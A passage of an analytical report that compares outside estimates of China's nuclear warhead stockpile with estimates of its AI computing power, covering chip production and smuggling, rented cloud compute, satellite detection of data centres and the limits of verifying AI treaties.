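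China has most of the launchers it would need to field 1,000 warheads. One warhead in every desert silo and on every DF-26 launcher would bring the FAS total to about 990. China could get past 1,000 without the extra DF-26 warheads if it put two warheads on each silo missile. But the DF-26 also has conventional roles, and nobody has confirmed that the silo missiles carry multiple warheads.

The estimated increase of 20 warheads in 2025 is weak evidence of a long slowdown. It is the difference between two rounded estimates and could easily be wrong by more than 20, and the Pentagon published no count for that year. The starting point matters even more. China would need to add only 38 warheads a year if it already had 850 in January 2026, but 138 a year if it had 450.

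In its review of the Pentagon's 2025 report, the Federation of American Scientists called the forecast of 1,000 warheads by 2030 "increasingly plausible". That judgment is reasonable if it allows for a delay of a few years. To reach that number by January 2030, China would have to return almost immediately to its fastest known rate of growth and stay there, so the early 2030s look more likely.

The Pentagon's 2021 forecast of 700 warheads by 2027 can be tested sooner. If China adds between 20 and 100 warheads during 2026, it will have 640 to 720 in January 2027, and the forecast will have been within 10 per cent. That would be far more accurate than any older forecast, probably because the Pentagon made it after construction had begun. However, the 2027 figure will also come from the Pentagon, or from FAS estimates that follow it, so the comparison would not reveal a constant error in the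 Pentagon's counts.

The forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035 has less support. The Pentagon has left it out of every edition of its report since 2023 without explaining why. It also omitted the joint forecast of 2001 from its 2005 and 2006 reports as the missiles fell behind schedule. That precedent suggests the Pentagon has doubts about the 2035 figure, but General Cotton still said in March 2025 that China would "at least" triple its stockpile by 2035. He gave no starting figure in the passage that Schneider quotes, but if he meant 600, the stockpile would reach 1,800 or more.

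In May 2025, the DIA forecast that China would have 700 ICBMs and at least 132 submarine missiles by 2035. Schneider's account of the forecast says "by 2025", but that must be an error, since the Pentagon counted only 400 ICBMs in 2025. With one warhead each, the forecast missiles would carry 832 warheads. Adding today's 120 warheads for the DF-26 and the bombers gives 952, so China would reach 1,500 only if many of its long-range missiles carried more than one warhead.

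### Claims that China will reach parity

Several American officials have gone beyond the Pentagon's forecasts. On 30 September 2025 President Trump told senior officers that China would be "equal" in nuclear weapons in five years, and in February 2026 Christopher Yeaw of the State Department spoke of possible parity within four or five years. Two other statements from 2026, as quoted by Schneider, give no number or date. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that the United States "could soon face" two nuclear peers, and Thomas DiNanno said that China was pursuing an arsenal close to the American and Russian ones.

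To match the American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads in four or five years, China would have to add 3,080, or roughly 620 to 770 a year. That is about as many each year as it has accumulated since 1964. At 4 kilograms each, the new warheads would need about 12 tonnes of plutonium, four times China's estimated stock. The Pentagon's forecast for 2030 is just over a quarter of the American total, and even 1,500 warheads would be only about 40 per cent.

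Parity is a more reasonable claim by some other measures. The Pentagon estimates that China has 400 ICBMs, about as many as the United States has in its silos. When someone pointed out the gap in warheads in 2021, Lieutenant General Thomas Bussiere, then the deputy head of Strategic Command, answered that "we don't approach it from purely a numbers game". He wanted to consider which forces each side had fielded and how ready they were. Those things matter in a war, but China is even further behind on readiness because it keeps nearly all its warheads in storage.

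## How outsiders estimate China's AI computing power

AI compute is the computing capacity available to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers are trying to estimate how much compute China has despite these restrictions. Some add up the chips that China has made or obtained. Others calculate how many chips individual data centres could power.

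Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. To convert another chip, analysts divide its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The sum is then:

compute in China = domestic production + legal imports + smuggled chips − retired chips

Domestic production includes chips that China makes from stockpiled foreign parts.

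### Chips made in China

In 2025 US officials estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than about 200,000 of them that year. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, now estimates that it made 800,000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used that number for a very aggressive scenario. Foreign parts may explain some of the gap. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

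To estimate production, analysts calculate two limits and take the lower one:

limit from wafers = wafers × working dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip

limit from memory = memory available ÷ memory per chip

Chip factories cut small processors, called dies, from discs of silicon called wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, is only 26 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for its Taiwanese rival TSMC.

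Even with this yield, SMIC has plenty of wafers. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A standard wafer has room for about 140 of these dies. Of those, 36 would work, enough for 18 chips. SMIC could make 1.5 million chips a year from about 7,000 wafers a month, an eighth of its capacity.

The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, using memory from several sources:

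| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. That figure supports the total but not the breakdown by chip type, which Epoch calls uncertain.

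The 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Epoch's *AI chip sales* covers five chip designers, of which Huawei is the only Chinese one, so the dataset leaves out any chips made by Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors.

### Legal imports and smuggled chips

Legal imports are easier to estimate because Nvidia reports its sales. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, before the US restricted them in April 2025. Together, those chips have about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s.

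The United States later licensed sales of the more powerful H200, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that none had shipped. Washington required buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware mostly abroad. The first deliveries reportedly came in July 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

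Smuggled chips are the most uncertain item. The main estimates are:

| Estimate by | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

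Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) examines both the exporting and the receiving end of the trade. For the exporting end, Epoch collected indictments and press investigations covering chips equivalent to about 282,000 Nvidia H100s. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of this total, though neither proves how many chips are now in China. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. In the second, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

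Epoch then allows for smuggling that nobody has detected:

smuggled chips = alleged diversions × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversions reached China, total smuggling is about 190,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80 per cent, or 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Epoch considers both rates possible and uses a median of about 25 per cent, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud found detection rates of 25 and 33 per cent. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than tax evasion, so the median is little more than an educated guess.

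Epoch's second method starts at the Chinese end and multiplies the number of dealers by their annual sales. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 for the first method. The medians are fairly close, but the ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. The three estimates in the table are also not independent, because Epoch took much of its dealer model from CNAS and the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS estimate.

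The market data behind outside estimates of China's AI computing power are poor. CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese websites. Where sellers stated their stock, the numbers implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Trade records provide another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. Individual shipments are much harder to trace. C4ADS, an American non-profit, could document only $13.4 million of chips passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's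 *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

Outsiders sometimes trace a single machine. El Financiero's *Nvidia, en ‘aprietos’* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg investigation, describes a Chinese company that offered a rack of 72 banned Nvidia chips in Shanghai as security for a loan. Reporters found the rack's serial number in the loan documents and looked it up in a public warranty database. Nvidia's chief executive had once argued that such racks, which can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes, were too big to smuggle. The discovery is good evidence against that, but 72 chips barely affect an estimate of several hundred thousand chips.

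Serial numbers can also mislead. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress cites a report that smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

Retired chips have little effect on the estimates so far, because most of the world's AI computing power is in new chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the last two years account for 84 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. China's stock may be somewhat older.

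Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) from legal imports and its own production by the end of 2025. Including smuggled chips raises the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. The uncertainty about smuggling, 1.3 million H100e, is larger than the other two sources combined.

### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad. These chips never enter China, so they belong in a separate total, but a company can train a model on them just as well.

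Estimates of how much US computing power China rents through the cloud vary even more than estimates of smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper figure is an outer limit because it counts everything American cloud companies own except what American AI developers rent. The cloud companies may know how much they rent to Chinese customers, but they don't publish it.

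The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, puts the capacity at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of the compute available to China. By November it had lowered this estimate to about a fifth, according to its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The later estimate used a new model, so the drop does not show that Chinese companies were renting less.

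ChinaTalk argues that rented chips matter more for the most advanced models because they are in much larger clusters than chips in China. If one counts only compute suitable for training such models, the rented share rises to a third. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. Those companies must have rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones, but one can't tell which from the models.

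On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. If the department enforces the rule, it could learn much more about how many chips Chinese companies rent. For now the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States.

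### From a building to its chips

The second method starts with a data centre's electricity supply:

chips = site power ÷ overhead factor ÷ power per installed chip

The overhead factor allows for cooling and electrical losses. Power per installed chip includes the chip's share of the server and network around it. For a 100-megawatt site with an overhead factor of 1.25 and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, typical assumptions for H100s, the result is:

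100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.25 ÷ 1.4 kilowatts = about 57,000 chips

The same site would have much less compute with Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e and uses 170 megawatts for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. For a 100-megawatt site, this means:

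| Chips installed | Kilowatts per H100e | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's latest | 0.84 | 95,000 H100e |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 | 57,000 H100e |
| Huawei, as at Horinger | 2.1 | 38,000 H100e |

The Chinese site would have 40 per cent of the compute of a site that used the same power to run Nvidia's latest chips. An analyst who found the right building and measured its power perfectly could still be wrong about its compute by a factor of 2.5 if they mistook one kind of chip for the other.

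Epoch estimates the Horinger campus's power from its cooling equipment, which has to remove almost all the heat that the computers produce. It counts the cooling units in satellite images, measures their size and calculates how much heat they can remove. One part of the campus has too little cooling for AI work, so Epoch leaves it out. To tell whether a building is running, Epoch looks for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured streaks on the fans, which show that the fans are turning.

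Epoch found four buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts, and compared this with the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). But this equipment shows only how much power the buildings could use. According to local reports, about 76 per cent of racks in the area are occupied, so Epoch scales down the capacity and estimates that the site will use about 216 megawatts once the fourth building opens.

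Satellite images don't show which chips a site contains. Epoch assumes about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, based on Huawei's sales and the usual delay between sale and installation. The site estimate therefore relies partly on the chip count, so it is not a fully independent check on it.

Fans are also an imperfect guide to power. Jacobs reports in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom* that Epoch's estimates of cooling capacity can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed. For the American sites it studied first, Epoch was 80 per cent confident that the true figure lay between 66 and 150 per cent of its estimate, according to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*.

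### How much the site data cover

Those first 13 sites, all in the United States, had about 2.5 million H100e, or 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in November 2025. Epoch could also use American building permits and other public records to study them. It has since added Chinese sites, including Horinger and another Huawei campus at Wuhu. Horinger has only 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest American site, and probably about 3 per cent of China's total.

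Outsiders have many more sites to find in China. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a government-affiliated Chinese institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. Some of these may never open, or may open with few chips, so the number of announcements is a poor measure of compute.

Epoch also maintains a separate dataset of AI clusters, groups of chips that work together. The Federal Reserve (2026) used it to compare countries, but warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The Fed left China out of its chart of planned clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, notes that a cluster's location does not necessarily show who uses it, since customers can rent many clusters remotely.

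Companies rarely publish figures that would test these estimates. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* converts to 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. The disclosure removes the uncertainty about power but does not test the conversion, because OpenAI did not give a matching chip count. No large Chinese developer has made a comparable disclosure, and outsiders have disagreed widely about one of the best known.

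### How many chips DeepSeek had

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek said in its V3 technical report that it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. A month later Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought only about 10,000 were H100s and many of the others were versions Nvidia had designed for China.

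The numbers differ so much mainly because DeepSeek gave the number of chips it used to train one model, while Wang and SemiAnalysis were estimating all the chips the company could use. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, which is 57 days on 2,048 chips. With 50,000 similar chips, the same work would take about 56 hours if it could be divided perfectly. The training figures are therefore consistent with either a small fleet or a large one.

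Wang and SemiAnalysis disagreed about the type of chip. The type matters because DeepSeek could have legally bought H800s until October 2023, but not H100s once the first controls took effect. Neither published a DeepSeek document that would settle the question.

Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a later leak, a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, equates about 16,000 Huawei chips with 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* rates an Ascend 910C at a third of a Blackwell, which would make 16,000 of them equal to about 5,300 Blackwells. Epoch's comparison of the Ascend 950 with Nvidia's B300, using 4-bit operations, would make the same number of Ascend 950s equal to only about 2,400 B300s. Even a correct chip count from inside the company therefore leaves a twofold range in compute, unless one also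 knows the chip model and the performance measure used.

### The current range

ChinaTalk's April 2026 chip count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, gives a total of about 2.8 million H100e, including rented capacity. A separate ChinaTalk study, *A Demand-Side Analysis*, bases its estimate on the AI work that Chinese companies do and also gets about 2.8 million. That estimate assumes that 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, but the study's plausible range is 10 to 30 per cent. The same work would need 5.6 million H100e at 10 per cent and only 1.9 million at 30 per cent, so the match only weakly confirms the chip count.

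Later in 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated 4.6 million, or about 3.6 million without rented capacity. Some of the increase since April comes from chips China has added, and some probably comes from different assumptions.

Unlike its warhead stockpile, China's AI compute has an official total. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives it as 788 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) in June 2025. Inc. Russia reports a newer figure of 1,882 exaflops from China's industry ministry. The first figure refers to 16-bit operations. If the second does too, they equal about 0.8 million and 1.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e). These totals are close to some outside estimates, but outsiders can't easily check which machines the ministry counted.

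The total computing power inside China at the end of 2026 is probably between 2.5 and 4.5 million H100e. No organisation has published this range. Adding Huawei's estimated 2026 production to the 1.5 to 2.8 million that Epoch's figures imply for the end of 2025 gives 2.4 to 3.7 million. The rest allows for chips that China smuggled or imported legally during 2026, and for smaller Chinese manufacturers. The range excludes rented capacity, which would add perhaps another million. It also doesn't account for differences in software and memory that probably make Huawei's chips less useful in practice than their H100e figure suggests.

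Epoch estimated in October 2026 that China had about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 72 per cent. The estimate covers chips since 2022, including those made in China, and relies on customs records, which can miss chips that smugglers declared as something else. It counts chips by where they ended up, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count towards Malaysia.

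## What the nuclear record implies for estimates of AI computing power

Outsiders know China's AI computing power about as imprecisely as they know its warhead stockpile. In both cases, the top of the probable range is almost twice the bottom. But the errors arise at different steps:

| Step | Evidence for warheads | Evidence for AI compute | Compared with warheads, AI compute is |
|---|---|---|---|
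| Finding sites | Images of silos, garages and piers | Images of large buildings with power and cooling equipment | Easier, unless someone hides the site |
| Counting units | Launchers and loading assumptions | Sales, customs and smuggling records | Harder |
| Converting units into capability | Yield, range, warheads per missile | Chip speed, software, size of clusters | Harder |
| Setting an upper limit | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Output of a few chip and memory factories | Easier for now |
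| Reading official statements | Policy phrases without numbers | Published national totals | Easier |
| Forecasting | Construction and leaders' speeches | Growth rates and chip supply | Harder |

### Finding the sites

A large data centre can't move, and it uses electricity and gives off heat for as long as it runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that a site with 10,000 H100e needs about 10 megawatts. The computers would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but their cooling towers would be unusual for a building that size. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

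Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program detected every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. They acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100e depends on this single analysis. The threshold also depends on which chips a site uses. At the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus, 10,000 H100e would need about 26 megawatts including cooling, so a site with Huawei chips would be easier to spot than one with smuggled Nvidia chips.

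*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, also from the Federation of American Scientists, examines a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and the Colossus site in Memphis. It found that company announcements did not always match the images. It focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings. Epoch told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI compute.

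AI data centres have far more lookalikes than missile silos do. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some much larger than 10 megawatts. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think satellite images are unlikely to tell AI data centres from other kinds. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

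### Hiding a data centre

The 10-megawatt threshold applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They give no probabilities, and whether such a site would be found depends partly on the secret capabilities of intelligence agencies.

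Chip ownership data set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, which would leave at most about a million chips for a hidden cluster. That is only 5 per cent of the world's chips, but if they were all in China and as powerful as an H100, their compute would be 22 to 40 per cent of what China probably has.

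*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a country could hide 100,000 H100e under the sea. This is technically feasible, but large training runs need frequent repairs by hand, which are extremely difficult underwater. Satellites could probably detect construction, especially if investigators also tracked suppliers. The finished site would be much harder to find, though underwater microphones might help.

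A mine would be a more practical hiding place. Technicians could reach the machines, and the builders could disguise the excavation as mining and generate their own electricity. As at Hami, satellite images might show the tunnels but not what was inside them.

A country could also spread its chips over many small sites. A hundred H100e fit in a 12-metre container without noticeable external cooling, so 10,000 would fill a hundred containers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such a network would be exposed because at least one of the technicians needed to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites would probably talk. This argument is much weaker for a hundred containers. Workers can also keep a secret for a long time, since the public learned of the Yumen silos from satellite images, not from anyone who built them.

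A member of MIRI's governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e of compute would stay hidden even under an agreement with inspections. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). That figure applies to a US-China agreement that the group proposes in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. The proposal assumes that both governments cooperate and that investigators can use chip makers' customer records. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group calls its analysis of covert projects a best guess and says its members had different intuitions about it.

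China would be a hard test of the 98.5 per cent estimate. The other 1.5 per cent of its chips would be only about 38,000 to 68,000 H100e, while Epoch's range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100e wide. Nvidia's customer records would be little help in finding smuggled chips, because smugglers conceal the real buyer. Inspectors would need Chinese records, searches or informants to find almost all of these chips.

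### Counting chips and judging what they can do

Chips are harder to count than launchers because they are small, change hands and have many owners. C4ADS (2026), the American non-profit that traced chip shipments through South-East Asia, also searched Chinese government records. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The records are good evidence that smuggled chips reach Chinese institutions, but they cover far too few chips to show how many China has.

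Analysts have one advantage with data centres that they lack with missile silos. Working chips give off heat, so signs of cooling can show that a data centre is running, though not who is using it.

Estimates of China's AI computing power need to consider who uses the chips, because Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries. Nothing comparable exists for warheads. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. A data centre's location would therefore be a poor guide to which country controls its chips. The operator may not be the user either, and Epoch notes that rental agreements for particular sites are sometimes secret.

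Converting a count into capability is also harder for chips than for warheads. A warhead's destructive power depends mainly on its yield, which analysts can estimate from tests, while a chip's value depends on its software, how many other chips it works with and what its owner runs on it. AI chips are far more flexible than dual-capable missiles, since a company can use the same chips to serve customers one day and train a military model the next.

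*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that concentrated computing power matters more than national totals. China does not need parity with the United States for nuclear deterrence, and it would not need parity in computing power if one of its companies had enough chips for a leading model. The study's benchmark is xAI's cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would be only 2 to 4 per cent of China's probable total, so an analyst could know that total to within 5 per cent and still not know whether such a cluster existed.

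The number of chips a country has limits the size of the models it can train, but it is a poor guide to how quickly its researchers will find better methods, because some research needs hardly any chips. MIRI cites early findings that about two thirds of recent innovations in AI methods required less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide.

### Production limits and official totals

Analysts can use current production to set an upper limit on the number of chips, but to estimate China's plutonium they have to reconstruct what two reactors did decades ago. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chip production is also a better guide to the number of chips in use than plutonium is to the number of warheads, because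 idle chips quickly lose value, while Britain can store plutonium for decades.

This limit can still be badly wrong. Epoch's figure for Huawei's output in 2025 is four times US officials' maximum estimate, and foreign parts may explain some of the difference. By comparison, Zhang's revision raised the estimate of China's plutonium stock by only about 60 per cent. Foreign manufacturers' records will also become less useful as China makes more of its own memory.

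China's official computing power total is easy to misread. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a South China Morning Post article, compares the industry ministry's total of 1,882 exaflops with that of China's machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers. The list uses more demanding calculations than the ministry does, so in the list's units the ministry's total would be about 120 to 230 exaflops, or roughly 400 to 700 times the Top500 figure. Much of the remaining gap can be explained without secret computers, because the list covers individual supercomputers and China has stopped submitting its best ones.

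Totals from different years may not be comparable. CSET's translation of the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* gives 135 exaflops for 2020, but most of that was ordinary computing. An analyst who compared it with the later AI totals would get the growth rate wrong. The ministry also has a reason to count generously, because it wants to promote the industry.

### Forecasts and old estimates

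Forecasts of computing power can fail within months. In November 2025 Tao reported a projection by IDC, a market research company, that China would have 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year and 2,782 by 2028. Steady growth between those dates would have meant about 1,160 in April 2026. The ministry reported 1,882 that month, so the forecast was already almost 40 per cent too low. The Pentagon's 2020 forecast that China's nuclear stockpile would double took years to fall short by a similar percentage. However, the ministry may have changed what it counts, which would make the computing forecast look worse than it was.

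Estimates of computing power also go out of date sooner than warhead estimates. Outsiders took about 15 months to find the Yumen silos. If China's AI compute grew by 60 per cent in 2026, roughly what the ranges for the end of 2025 and 2026 imply, a 15-month-old estimate would miss about 44 per cent of China's current compute. If China added 100 warheads a year, an estimate of 600 warheads would miss only 17 per cent of the current stockpile after the same delay.

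### Warning of a build-up and verifying a limit

An estimate can be accurate enough to warn of a build-up but too inaccurate to verify a treaty. Suppose a treaty limits a country to 100 units of computing power, and outsiders can estimate its total to within 30 per cent. Their estimate could be anywhere from 70 to 130 if the country complies, and from 84 to 156 if it cheats and has 120 units. An estimate of 110 would therefore not show whether the country was cheating.

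The outsiders can choose how high an estimate has to be before they accuse the country of cheating. If all errors within 30 per cent are equally likely, the results are:

| Accuse if the estimate is above | Chance of accusing a country with 100 units | Chance of catching a country with 120 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 78% |
| 115 | 25% | 57% |
| 130 | 0% | 36% |

To catch every such violation without ever accusing an honest country, the highest estimate for 100 units must be below the lowest for 120:

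100 × (1 + error) < 120 × (1 − error)

The error must therefore be less than about 9 per cent. With an error of 30 per cent, the country could have up to 186 units before detection was certain.

The same estimate, accurate to within 30 per cent, can detect a large build-up. If the country went from 100 units to 300, the range of possible estimates would rise from 70–130 to 210–390, and the two ranges do not overlap. The Pentagon's count of Chinese warheads rose from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s at the end of 2024. Even if each count was wrong by 30 per cent, the stockpile had grown. But counts with that much error could not have shown whether China was exceeding a limit of 600 warheads by 120.

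Outside estimates of China's AI compute could not verify compliance with a limit either. Exceeding a cap of 3.5 million H100 equivalents by 20 per cent would add 700,000, about half the width of Epoch's range for smuggled chips alone.

Verification needs to be accurate enough to detect a dangerous amount of cheating. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of a country's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military advantage. If that is right, an agreement could tolerate some hidden chips at first. But Astral Codex Ten warns that better chips and methods will steadily reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous AI, so the tolerable error will shrink.

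### What nuclear inspections achieved

States verified most nuclear limits using more than outside estimates. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is an early account of what this history implies for AI. Some American agreements with Moscow relied on satellites and presumably spies, while others, such as New START, added regular declarations and inspections. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, though undetected violations would not appear in that record.

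The International Atomic Energy Agency's older, weaker inspections concentrated on nuclear sites that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite these inspections. Baker nevertheless concluded that states could make the main problems of verifying AI agreements manageable if they developed ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and set up, in advance, a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly.

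Later proposals still focus less on secret sites than on declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including those from Ben Harack's group at Oxford, Baker's group at RAND, and Scher and Thiergart at MIRI. All three groups would use satellites to search for hidden sites and would protect whistleblowers. The Oxford and MIRI proposals also include monitoring electricity use, and MIRI's adds sensors that detect underground construction.

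The RAND proposal, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), would also use data centre suppliers' records and check building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. It acknowledges that training on thousands of consumer devices would undermine the checks that focus on AI chips if it became effective enough.

Even at a declared data centre, an electricity meter alone would not be enough to verify how much computing takes place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an operator could hide computation equal to at least 41 per cent of a machine's declared capacity from a power meter, but that further inspection rights could reduce the undetectable amount to about 6 per cent. Inspectors with those rights could detect a 20 per cent violation at a declared site, but the rights would not help them find an undeclared one.

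### Whether the comparison is too weak

One objection is that nuclear weapons and AI are too different for one to guide policy on the other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. No equivalent method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to an agreement about how AI systems behave, but it matters less for a limit on computing power, because chips, buildings and electricity are physical too.

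Unlike nuclear weapons, most AI chips belong to private companies that use them for ordinary business, so inspections could expose commercial secrets and interrupt paying work. Baker expected states to be less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a lower priority, though he thought this might change.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that analysts make the same kinds of mistakes in both fields. Analysts can misjudge a data centre's power from its cooling fans, as they misjudged the Lanzhou uranium plant's output from its floor area. In both fields, estimates that seem independent draw on each other, and analysts can count sites accurately but still be badly wrong about what is inside them.

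The nuclear record can help analysts decide which assumptions to check when estimating AI computing power, but not predict the size of the error. A 30 per cent error in a warhead count is no reason to expect the same error in a chip count. In estimates of China's AI computing power, the assumed number of smuggled chips most needs checking. CNAS has proposed that a joint team from the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies investigate how many chips are smuggled and where they go.
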